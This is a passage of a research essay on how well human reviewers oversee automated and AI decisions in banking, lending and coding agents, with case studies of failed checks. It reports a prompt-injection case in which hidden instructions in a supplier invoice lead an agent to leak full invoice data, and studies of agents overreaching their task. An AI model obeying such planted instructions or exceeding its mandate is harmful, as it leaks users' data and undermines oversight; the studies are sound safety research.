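Participants in the same loan experiment saw the AI's confidence in each prediction. High confidence made them rely on the AI more and reduced their mental effort. This is useful only if the AI is rarely confident when it is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence scores nor explanations significantly changed how well people and AI performed together.

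Making reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer has better support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice first, some had to wait for the advice, and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these participants accepted wrong advice less often than those who were simply shown the advice with an explanation. People liked the most effective designs least, so a bank should expect complaints from its staff.

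Participants in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* all made their own loan decision before they saw the AI's, but still relied on the AI too much when they could change their answer. Deciding first also requires a full human decision on every case, so it suits large or unusual loans better than a queue of 500 payments.

### Accountability, training and seeded errors

The best-known experiments on accountability and training come from aviation research. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in *Accountability and automation bias* that students in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This is evidence that accountability can help people detect errors, though probably not if they mainly have to account for their speed.

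In another flight simulation that year, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught some participants about automation bias. The training made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the system, but they were just as likely to miss a problem when the system raised no alarm. Working in pairs did not reduce either kind of error. Dual authorisation in banks may have the same weakness, particularly if both people look at the same screen.

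Practice with real failures may work better than a lecture about bias. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although most still checked less than they should have. Repetition alone seems to help less. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine reported an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

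More recent evidence on feedback comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), which gave 36 programmers six short tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was right in two tasks, contained a defect that made the automatic tests fail in two, and contained a silent defect that the tests missed in the other two. The programmers were told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

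The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. After three tasks they saw how their solutions had performed, and their fix rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Feedback probably contributed, but everyone received it, so practice may explain some of the gain.

Seeded errors may affect reviewers much as visible failures do, since both remind a reviewer that the system can be wrong. Programmers caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure. If a task with correct code came in between, they caught only one of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect fades that quickly, an annual test with planted invoices would do little to keep reviewers alert, though it would still measure their detection rate.

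In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested something closer to regular seeding on people searching images for targets like those in airport baggage. People missed far more targets when 1% or 2% of images contained one than when half did. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked, and the benefit carried over into the periods when targets were rare. A bank could copy this by starting a shift with ten minutes of known good and bad payments and telling the reviewer at once about each mistake. Nobody seems to have tested this on payment reviewers.

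### Approving what an agent does

Experiments on AI agents now measure how often people stop a bad action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses a financial example throughout. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the full invoice lines into a file. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the agent may send files, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

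Eighty unpaid volunteers, split into four equal groups, each judged 12 requests of this general kind, half of them unsafe. The first group saw a short description of the action, and the second saw its exact details. The third also saw the user's original instructions and a full log in time order. The fourth saw the same facts as the log, organized around one sentence saying what the action would do, such as sending the auditor a file built from raw invoice lines.

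| Screen | Detection rate | False reversal rate | Median time | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds | 16% |
| Exact details | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds | 15% |
| Full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds | 16% |
| Arranged around the consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds | 16% |

The last column gives the break-even rate, f/(d + f). Better screens helped people tell safe requests from unsafe ones, but people also refused more of the safe ones, so the break-even rate barely changed. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, all four reviews would do more harm than good when fewer than about 15% of requests are unsafe. If only 1% are unsafe, a missed unsafe action would have to do about 18 times as much harm as a wrongly refused safe one for review to break even. That is plausible for leaked customer records or a stolen payment, but not for a misfiled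 invoice.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging the log lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 8 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 20 points to an increase of 4. Rearranging the log made no difference in cases that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. An example would be a payment to an account number that the agent had changed earlier.

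Hossain and colleagues also let the software behind the screen block actions on its own. They tested it with two small AI models as agents, each facing 120 attacks. Blocking cut the number of unsafe actions carried out from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other, but each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. In these tests, the software had a complete record of what the agents did. When the record had gaps, the share of violations it detected among those that built up over several steps fell from 86% to 64%. A bank could let such software stop clear violations and send cases with incomplete records to people.

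People are less reliable supervisors when the agent's action looks helpful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 adults from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the required ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

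Some of these errors are debatable. Of the 34 people who reviewed every action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the overreach, but a third still let the agent read the bank transactions, although nobody had asked it to.

In a second group, an AI model cleared eight harmless actions and sent reviewers the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. This raised the share of overreach in their queue from 39% to 70%, yet reviewers blocked only 54% of the overreach cases. The filtering removed almost half of their decisions and let slightly more of the required work through, but it did not make them better at spotting bad actions.

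Before the day began, a third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only 40% of the overreach. In 114 of their 140 rules, they told the agent to ask each time, and they then approved two thirds of the overreach it asked about. Yan's comparison is weaker for this group because some of its members joined after random assignment ended. Even so, banks have reason to be wary of a policy that mostly tells the agent to ask, because it postpones decisions to a busier moment.

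The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* had much more time than this. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Detection rose from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, although there were only six and seven people in those groups. Experience with AI agents made no difference. When programmers missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so a bank cannot find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

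Supervising an agent can also protect people from manipulation that would have worked on them directly. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight web tasks themselves and watched an agent do eight others, on pages designed to manipulate users. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary of the results, supervising helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load. Participants could object simply by skipping the agent's actions, whereas a payments employee who stops the agent still has to get the supplier paid.

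### What experiments cannot show

These detection rates can't simply be applied to a bank. Half of the requests in Hossain's experiment were unsafe, 39% of the actions in Yan's went too far, and three of the FCA's five credit decisions were wrong. In the earlier payments example, only one decision in 100 is wrong. Wolfe's results suggest that reviewers would miss many more errors at that rate. They also suggest that reviewers would overturn fewer correct decisions, so the break-even rate of 15% to 16% may not hold either.

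The sessions were also short, about 20 minutes for Hossain's volunteers and about 11 for Yan's participants. That is too little time for boredom to set in or for a reviewer to see the agent succeed 2,000 times in a row. Experiments this short may well make human review look better than it is after years on the job.

Other differences suggest the opposite. A payments employee knows her suppliers, can phone one of them and can ask a colleague about an odd invoice, while the volunteers had only a screen. She also has more to lose, since Yan's participants received $10 whatever they approved and no real money left anyone's account. These experiments cannot show whether fear of blame makes a professional check more carefully or just refuse more often.

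A trial with real loan officers would resolve some of these doubts. The registered plan for *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* is to train an AI assistant on a bank's past loans, give it to randomly chosen officers and compare their credit decisions. Errors would still be hard to count, because the bank can't learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It can eventually check an officer's decision to approve a loan against the AI's advice, but it can't tell wrongful refusals from correct ones.

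## What operating records and surveys show

Some lenders and software companies have let researchers see which loans their reviewers changed, which alerts they closed and which requests they approved during months of real work. These operating records cover few firms, but for loans they eventually show who repaid. Surveys cover many more firms, but they collect what people say about supervision, and researchers rarely compare those answers with what reviewers do.

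### When lenders can adjust the model

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a field experiment with 428 companies that sell goods on credit. These lenders subscribe to a credit information service, Credit2B, whose neural network predicts which customers will pay late and recommends a credit limit for each. In December 2018 the service gave half of the lenders, chosen at random, a slider for adjusting the limit to reflect their "expertise and private information". The other half saw only the model's figures.

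Random assignment let Costello and colleagues identify the slider's effect by comparing how each group's results changed once it was introduced. A lender that trusts its staff to overrule a model probably also hires and pays them differently, so a simple comparison with a stricter lender would mix these effects. Randomization spread such differences across both groups. Many of the lenders could already depart from the model, some only with a senior manager's approval, so the experiment measures the effect of extra discretion rather than the effect of having people involved at all.

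Lenders with the slider made many small cuts to credit and a few large increases, without extending more credit overall. Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more among their customers than in the other group. The gain came mainly from private firms with no social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private firms that were on social media, the model did just as well with less human input. A credit manager may know that a small bakery has just won a hotel contract, but she is unlikely to have information about a listed supermarket chain that the model lacks.

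Discretion made late payment worse among customers that several lenders were competing for. The lenders with the slider also won more orders, so they may have knowingly taken on risk to gain business. The model was trained only to predict late payment, so a manager who accepts a risky customer to gain sales will look mistaken by the model's standard.

Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions. The service did not save the slider's movements, so the researchers inferred them from the amounts lent. Costello sat on the service's advisory board.

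### People against the machine

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) examines a large American car lender that randomly assigned each loan application to its human underwriters or to an automated system. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. Random assignment gave the two groups similar applicants, so differences in the results came from the underwriting.

The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit than those handled by people, and their default rate was 6.8% lower. The machine's loans also carried interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher, so borrowers paid for some of the extra profit. People did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones.

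Incentives explain part of the gap. The lender restricted loans to high-risk borrowers when the loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, for example more than $25,000 for a $20,000 car. It bids against other lenders for each loan, and an underwriter could still offer a risky borrower a competitive rate just below the limit. Human underwriters approved riskier borrowers in that range and charged them less. After three years, the default rate on the machine's loans just below the limit was 8 percentage points lower than on the human underwriters' loans.

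These underwriters replaced the machine and never reviewed its decisions, so the experiment doesn't measure how often human reviewers catch the machine's errors. It is still relevant to deciding which cases to send to a person, because supervisors want people to review the riskiest and most complex decisions, and these underwriters did worst against the machine on those.

Costello's lenders did best with obscure borrowers, which seems to conflict with the car-loan findings. The lenders may have had information that the car-loan underwriters lacked. Jansen and colleagues called a car loan complex if default was hard to predict from the data on file, and the underwriters had little other information. A supplier's credit manager may have spoken to the customer recently. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor reason to send a case to a person, who should also have information the model lacks or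 be able to get it.

### Loan officers with the final say

A lender in China's Zhejiang province comes closer to having a human in the loop. It fully automated its small-business lending in 2021 but brought loan officers back in mid-2023. A new cap on interest rates had limited how much more the AI could charge risky borrowers, and the company wanted to reach customers who were hard to assess from data alone. The AI now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A randomly assigned officer then talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and decides.

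Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

Averaged over all loans, the officers' changes added profit worth 0.2% of the amount lent, but they lowered profit on about 43% of loans. Officers added more when their notes recorded things the AI had missed, such as a family's promise of support or the story behind a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the borrower's hometown, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and during the busiest hours of the day. They also did worse when they asked borrowers for data the AI had already processed, which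 Chen and colleagues take as a sign of distrust in the AI.

Each kind of extra information was associated with a gain of 0.2% to 0.5% of the amount lent. Each sign of personal ties, weak monitoring or pressure to meet targets was associated with a loss of 0.6% to 1%, and each sign of distrust or fatigue with a loss of 0.2% to 1.5%. Fatigue and pressure to meet targets can therefore easily cancel out the gain from a good interview.

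In July 2024, the company began judging officers on how their loans performed as well as on how many they approved. After that, personal ties and targets did less harm and extra information helped more, but fatigue and distrust of the AI did more harm. Other things may also have changed that summer, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

The average gain is also uncertain, because nobody can observe what each loan would have earned on the AI's terms. Chen and colleagues assume that the borrower would have been equally likely to default on those terms. Because the officers lent more, this assumption makes their larger loans to borrowers who repaid look like a clear gain. The findings on information, incentives and fatigue also held under other assumptions, so they are more reliable than the 0.2% figure.

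### Rare but well-aimed overrides

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loans better together than either did alone. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the improvement came from a fairly small number of corrections. Too much disagreement made decisions worse.

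Showing the evaluators the algorithm's reasons hardly changed how often they overruled it, but it made their overrides more accurate. The lender wrongly refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. The evaluators were more often right to disagree when the algorithm seemed to contradict itself, as it would if it listed a long record of prompt repayment as a reason to refuse a loan.

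Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a related experiment at a large Asian microloan company, where reviewers also decided best when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations. In laboratory experiments, explanations mostly raised people's confidence. Professional loan reviewers may be better than laboratory participants at noticing when an explanation makes no sense, though neither experiment tested that directly.

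### A banker's name on the advice

A person's involvement can also change what customers do. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks on advice about investing in personal loans. An AI model wrote the advice, and bankers had the final say. The bankers changed the advice considerably, but its average quality stayed about the same.

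Customers visiting a branch made their own investment choices and were then randomly assigned to receive the AI's advice, the bankers' version of it, or the bankers' version with no mention of AI. They followed the advice more closely when a banker had been involved, especially for riskier investments. A follow-up online experiment suggested that the banker's presence reassured people emotionally rather than convincing them that the advice was better.

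The customers earned more as a result, because the advice was good. But the same trust would make bad advice more harmful, so a bank that puts a banker's name on AI advice needs to be sure that the banker actually checks it. The bank can't tell this from how many customers accept the advice.

### Queues full of false alarms

Monitoring software flags transactions that may involve money laundering, and an analyst decides whether to close each alert or investigate it and perhaps report it to the authorities. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for American banks, reported in 2018 that a sample of banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. That is roughly one report for every 25 alerts, although a single report can cover several. Among banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports.

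If 24 alerts in 25 are false, an analyst who closes every alert unread will be right 96% of the time. The software's wrong decisions here are its false alarms, so the detection rate is the share of false alarms that the analyst closes. The danger is a high false reversal rate, which is the share of genuine alerts that she closes by mistake.

Suppose 40 of 1,000 alerts are genuine, and an analyst correctly closes 95% of the false alarms but wrongly closes 10% of the genuine alerts. She saves investigators from reading 912 false alarms and sends them 84 cases, of which 36 are genuine. The bank may never find out that she wrongly closed the other four genuine alerts, because money launderers won't report the mistake.

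Hospitals have published more than banks about how alert queues affect the people who review them. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported that primary-care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit. Bank analysts usually have to write down why they closed an alert, which may slow the habit of dismissing them, but after many alerts they may start pasting in the same explanation.

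Fear of blame, by contrast, pushes analysts to report too readily, because reporting a doubtful customer protects them and the bank even if the report is useless. The economist Előd Takáts showed in a 2011 model that heavy fines for missed cases can lead banks to report so much that the authorities can no longer pick out the important reports. The same team can close familiar alerts too quickly and report unfamiliar ones too readily.

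HSBC has said that a system it developed with Google cut false alarms by about 60%. In the example, the same reduction would leave 384 false alarms and 40 genuine alerts, so about nine alerts in ten would still be false.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

The most detailed records of people approving an AI agent's work come from software development. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to take an action, such as running a command, but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

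Most of the requests are probably harmless. To find out how often users approve dangerous ones, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

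In the laboratory experiment where half of an agent's requests were unsafe, people stopped between 45% and 76% of the unsafe ones. People did far worse in a test with one dangerous request among dozens, which is closer to what a payments team sees. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that people review these requests badly, because it published the results to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automated check.

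Many requests never reach a person. Almost half of active users of the agent's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. An employer could therefore truthfully say that its coding agent asks for approval even though its programmers have turned those requests off.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent work without manual approval more often than new users did. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, and in effect these users have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. Among customers who build directly on Anthropic's models,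 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks had some human oversight, compared with only 67% on complex ones.

Not all of this carries over to finance. A programmer can often test a change and undo it, whereas a bank may never recover an instant payment. A bank can also stop its staff from switching off approvals. But a payments employee faces the same long run of similar, mostly harmless requests in which the testers' detection rate fell. A bank could limit how many approvals an employee gives in a row and place its seeded test cases both early and late in the shift.

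The figures on plans offer some support for having people approve an agent's plan before it starts work. But a programmer may reject a plan because she has changed her mind about what she wants, so the 39% can't be treated as a detection rate.

### A vendor's study of itself

Records from agents inside financial firms are scarce. In October 2026 Zafin, which makes pricing software for banks, published figures on its own programmers' use of its agent platform. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap et al., 2026), written entirely by Zafin employees, covers 49 requests for new features in two of the company's products. People could review the work when a request came in, after the agent made a plan and after it finished. They intervened an average of 2.9 times per request, with a median of two.

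That figure shows that the agents still needed people, but it counts any steering or clarification as an intervention. Telling an agent where to put a button counts the same as stopping it from miscalculating a customer's interest. The study did not measure software quality or report how many defects reviewers caught or missed.

Zafin also reports that the agents reduced effort by 53%. Its developers estimated how long the work would have taken without the agents, and team leaders checked the estimates, but nobody did the same work both with and without the agents. Daya and colleagues say that governance controls remained intact, meaning that the review points, access limits and logs were in place. All of these could have been in place even if a reviewer approved work without examining it.

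### What firms say about oversight

In 2024, the Bank of England and the FCA surveyed almost 120 UK financial firms about their uses of AI. The firms reported that 55% of those uses involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of these were semi-autonomous, which the regulators defined as making a range of decisions alone but being designed to involve people in critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

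"Human oversight" in this survey therefore describes how a firm designed a system, whether or not anyone intervenes. The survey also counted uses of AI, not decisions, so a tool that drafts ten letters a week counts as much as a fraud model that screens a million payments a day. A tiny share of fully autonomous uses could account for most of a bank's automated decisions. Of the firms surveyed, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, which raises doubts about how well their staff could oversee it.

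The Financial Stability Board wrote in its June draft, based on surveys and industry contacts, that banks were quickly adopting AI for fraud detection, credit risk and document work, but were more cautious about using it for core financial decisions in customer-facing areas. That caution may explain why so few uses were fully autonomous. It also means these surveys provide little evidence of how review will work once agents take on those decisions.

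Moody's *Human in the loop* reports on a survey of 600 risk and compliance professionals worldwide. About 53% were using or trying AI, up from 30% in 2023. About 42% considered human oversight mandatory, and about 5% were comfortable with AI that works without human involvement. Moody's calls mandatory oversight the prevailing view, although fewer than half of the respondents held it.

Moody's summary does not define human oversight or give the wording of the question. It describes a compliance officer who signs off on each case, staff who monitor decisions the AI has already made, and a shift towards quality control. Someone who approves every alert and someone who samples one in 200 could therefore both have said that oversight is mandatory. The respondents work in the departments that do much of this oversight, and Moody's sells compliance software that uses AI, so neither is a neutral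 judge of how much oversight firms need.

### Where the two disagree

Nearly every AI system in the surveys has a person overseeing it, but firms could truthfully report this as human oversight even if that person misses six out of seven dangerous commands, or changes thousands of loans and reduces the profit on 43% of them. Both cases appear in the operating records.

Overreliance on AI is among the main worries in Moody's survey, and the approval records for coding agents support that concern. In the lending records, however, people did harm by intervening too much. A loan officer who has just spent half an hour with a borrower wants to act on her own opinion, while someone facing a fiftieth permission request mostly wants to get back to work. A lender might therefore require officers to name the fact the model missed before they change its terms, but a payments team would benefit more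 from having fewer requests to review.

Financial firms rarely publish the figures that would show how well their reviewers perform. These include the share of planted test cases that reviewers catch, the time they spend on each case, the number of cases per reviewer, and how often their overrides turn out to be right. For money laundering, the most important missing figure is the share of closed alerts that later proved to be genuine. Firms have some good reasons for secrecy, since a bank that admitted its reviewers missed most planted frauds would attract fraudsters. But they could give the figures to regulators in confidence. The next Bank of England and FCA survey could ask each firm whether it has ever planted errors to test its reviewers and, if so, how many of the last 100 they caught.

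## Case reports of human checks that failed

Court judgments and regulators' notices can describe a single failure in detail, down to which box an employee left empty or how many warnings fitted on a screen. Most of the cases below involve software that follows fixed rules, but they are still useful for thinking about AI because the reviewer's position is much the same. She looks at a screen that a colleague or a computer has filled in, decides whether to let the action go ahead, and usually has other cases waiting. The errors are less comparable, since a badly designed form tends to mislead people in the same way each time, while an AI system can make mistakes nobody has seen before.

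### Citibank's Revlon payment

In August 2020 Citibank was the agent for a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them to the lenders. On 11 August it was supposed to send about $7.8 million in interest. Instead it sent about $894 million, nearly all of it the bank's own money, and so repaid a loan that was not due until 2023.

In a February 2021 judgment, Judge Jesse Furman of the federal court in Manhattan explained how this happened. Some lenders were leaving the loan that day, and the easiest way to handle this in Citibank's software, Flexcube, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the loan in full. Staff would then direct the principal to a "wash account", an internal account, so that only the interest would leave the bank.

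To keep back the principal, Citibank's manual told staff to enter the wash account in three Flexcube fields, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. The contractor in India who prepared the payment entered it only under PRINCIPAL, a natural guess since he wanted to keep back the principal. Because the other two fields were unset, Flexcube sent the principal to the lenders.

Citibank required three people to agree to a payment of this size. A second contractor in India checked the entry, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval, writing that the principal was "going to wash". Both believed that filling in the PRINCIPAL field was enough. Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank and asked whether to continue. The warning did not include the amount, so it was consistent with the interest payment the staff expected to make.

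Everything the three Citibank reviewers needed was on the screen or in the manual, but they all misinterpreted it. Time pressure played no obvious part. If three reviewers each caught 60% of errors independently, together they would miss only 6.4% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Citibank's reviewers shared the same misunderstanding, so the second and third checks added almost nothing. A line reading "amount leaving the bank: $894 million" would probably have helped more than a fourth reviewer.

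Staff discovered the error the next day, and the manager at first reported that the wash account was not working. Some lenders returned the money, but ten investment managers kept about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could, but the appeals court reversed his ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). According to Law360's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win in $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022), the judges held that such a surprising repayment should have made the lenders suspect a mistake. Citibank settled with all ten that December. Loan contracts now commonly require lenders to return mistaken payments, which reduces the cost of an error but does not make it easier to spot.

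### Citigroup's 711 warnings

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes an error by a trader at Citigroup's London broker on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. This created an instruction to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The trader checked the size of the order, but a price feed was down, and the field the trader looked at multiplied the quantity by a default price of −1. It showed −58,000,000, which was the expected number apart from the minus sign. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

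A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. At five seconds each, reading them all would have taken about an hour. The warning about the total value included no figure because the market data was missing. The trader could either cancel the whole order or override all the warnings that could be overridden, and chose to override them.

Poor design explains much of what happened up to this point, but the final confirmation pop-up did show the total, by then about $196 billion, or more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader missed it and clicked OK.

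| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | $444 billion |
| Blocked before reaching the trading system | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after trading began | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

Automatic limits therefore stopped or suspended about $418 billion. The staff who were supposed to monitor trading did not stop any of the order. The usual monitoring staff were on leave and had handed over, eight minutes before the order, to a team that normally watched clients' trades. That team received 284 alerts about large orders and escalated none of them. When the market fell, it phoned other desks and searched the news for the cause. Another team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and that team raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled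 the order.

The trader caught the error. At 09:07, 11 minutes after the warnings appeared, the trader opened a separate risk system, expecting a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion. It showed a negative exposure of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader cancelled the order three minutes later, after several attempts. The sales cost Citigroup $48 million and coincided with a fall of just over 4% in a European share index.

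Within two weeks Citigroup had introduced an automatic block on any basket of shares worth more than $4 billion, similar to one its New York desk had had since 2013. Citigroup also cut the limit on each order within a basket from $2 billion to $250 million and restored a limit on price movements that it had loosened in 2020. The $4 billion block prevents a catastrophe, but it still lets through an order almost 70 times larger than the one this trader intended, which could still be a very expensive mistake.

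The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it a further £33.9 million for breaches that included ineffective risk management (*Final Notice*, 2024). The FCA criticised both the pop-up and the missing limits. A firm therefore can't count a warning as an effective control merely because someone has to click past it.

### Knight Capital's unread emails

Knight Capital, a large US broker, received warnings early enough to act on them, but it was nobody's job to do so. The US securities regulator, the SEC, describes the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on the servers that sent customers' orders to the market, but missed one of the eight. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work. The eighth server still contained an old function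 that no longer detected when it had completed an order.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing a group of Knight's staff. It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30, each naming the order router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. They had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it cost Knight any money.

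Once the market opened, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Senior staff could see an enormous position building up, but their monitoring tool did not display the firm's limits, lagged when trading was heavy and could not stop orders. Technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers malfunction too. Knight lost more than $460 million.

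In this human-on-the-loop arrangement, people were watching but had no instructions about when to step in. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Without it, capable technicians spent the 45 minutes diagnosing the software while it kept trading. A firm that supervises an AI agent this way needs to decide in advance what loss or behaviour should lead staff to switch it off, even before they understand what has gone wrong.

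Knight's senior managers had also signed off on its controls. In March 2012 the chief executive had to certify that the controls complied with the SEC's rules, but the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and the chief executive did not notice the difference. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar mistake.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls, according to the SEC (2013). The regulator also criticised Knight's narrow response to earlier incidents. When leftover test data cost it nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight fixed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could send faulty orders.

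### Signing in bulk

The reviewers at Citibank and Citigroup each had one transaction to check, but in the US "robo-signing" scandal of around 2010, there were too many documents to review. A mortgage company that wanted a court to approve a foreclosure often had to submit a sworn statement from someone who had checked the borrower's records. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, which allows less than a minute for each if he worked 160 hours. In 2011 Maine's highest court called one of his statements "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice".

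Federal regulators reviewed 2,800 foreclosure files at 14 companies and reported in April 2011 that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments. So most of the unread statements probably supported foreclosures that the lender was entitled to seek. But the regulators also found a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower was bankrupt or had begun a trial period of lower payments, and a careful reader could have stopped these.

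In 2012 the five largest mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with federal and state authorities. It required signers to know the facts in their statements and the companies to check a sample of statements every quarter. It also banned volume-based pay that encouraged haste. These terms addressed the cause better than punishing the signers would have, because no employee could have read 10,000 files a month properly.

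A decade later, ProPublica reported similar signing at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Cigna's system, called PxDx, compares the test or procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. Cigna (2025) denies that this simple matching is even an "algorithm". When the claim doesn't match the list, a company doctor signs the refusal.

According to internal documents ProPublica obtained in its 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours if each claim had taken five minutes. Former employees said the doctors signed the refusals in batches and never opened the patient's file. Each doctor also received a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had handled.

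One patient, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer read the records and overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so few errors would be found this way.

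Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that a refusal never prevents treatment because the review happens afterwards. It also said the claim that its doctors reject cases without examining them was "incorrect", but declined to give details. In court, it has called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

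Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plans. Like the EU Court of Justice in the SCHUFA case, the judge considered how the decision was actually made, not just who signed it.

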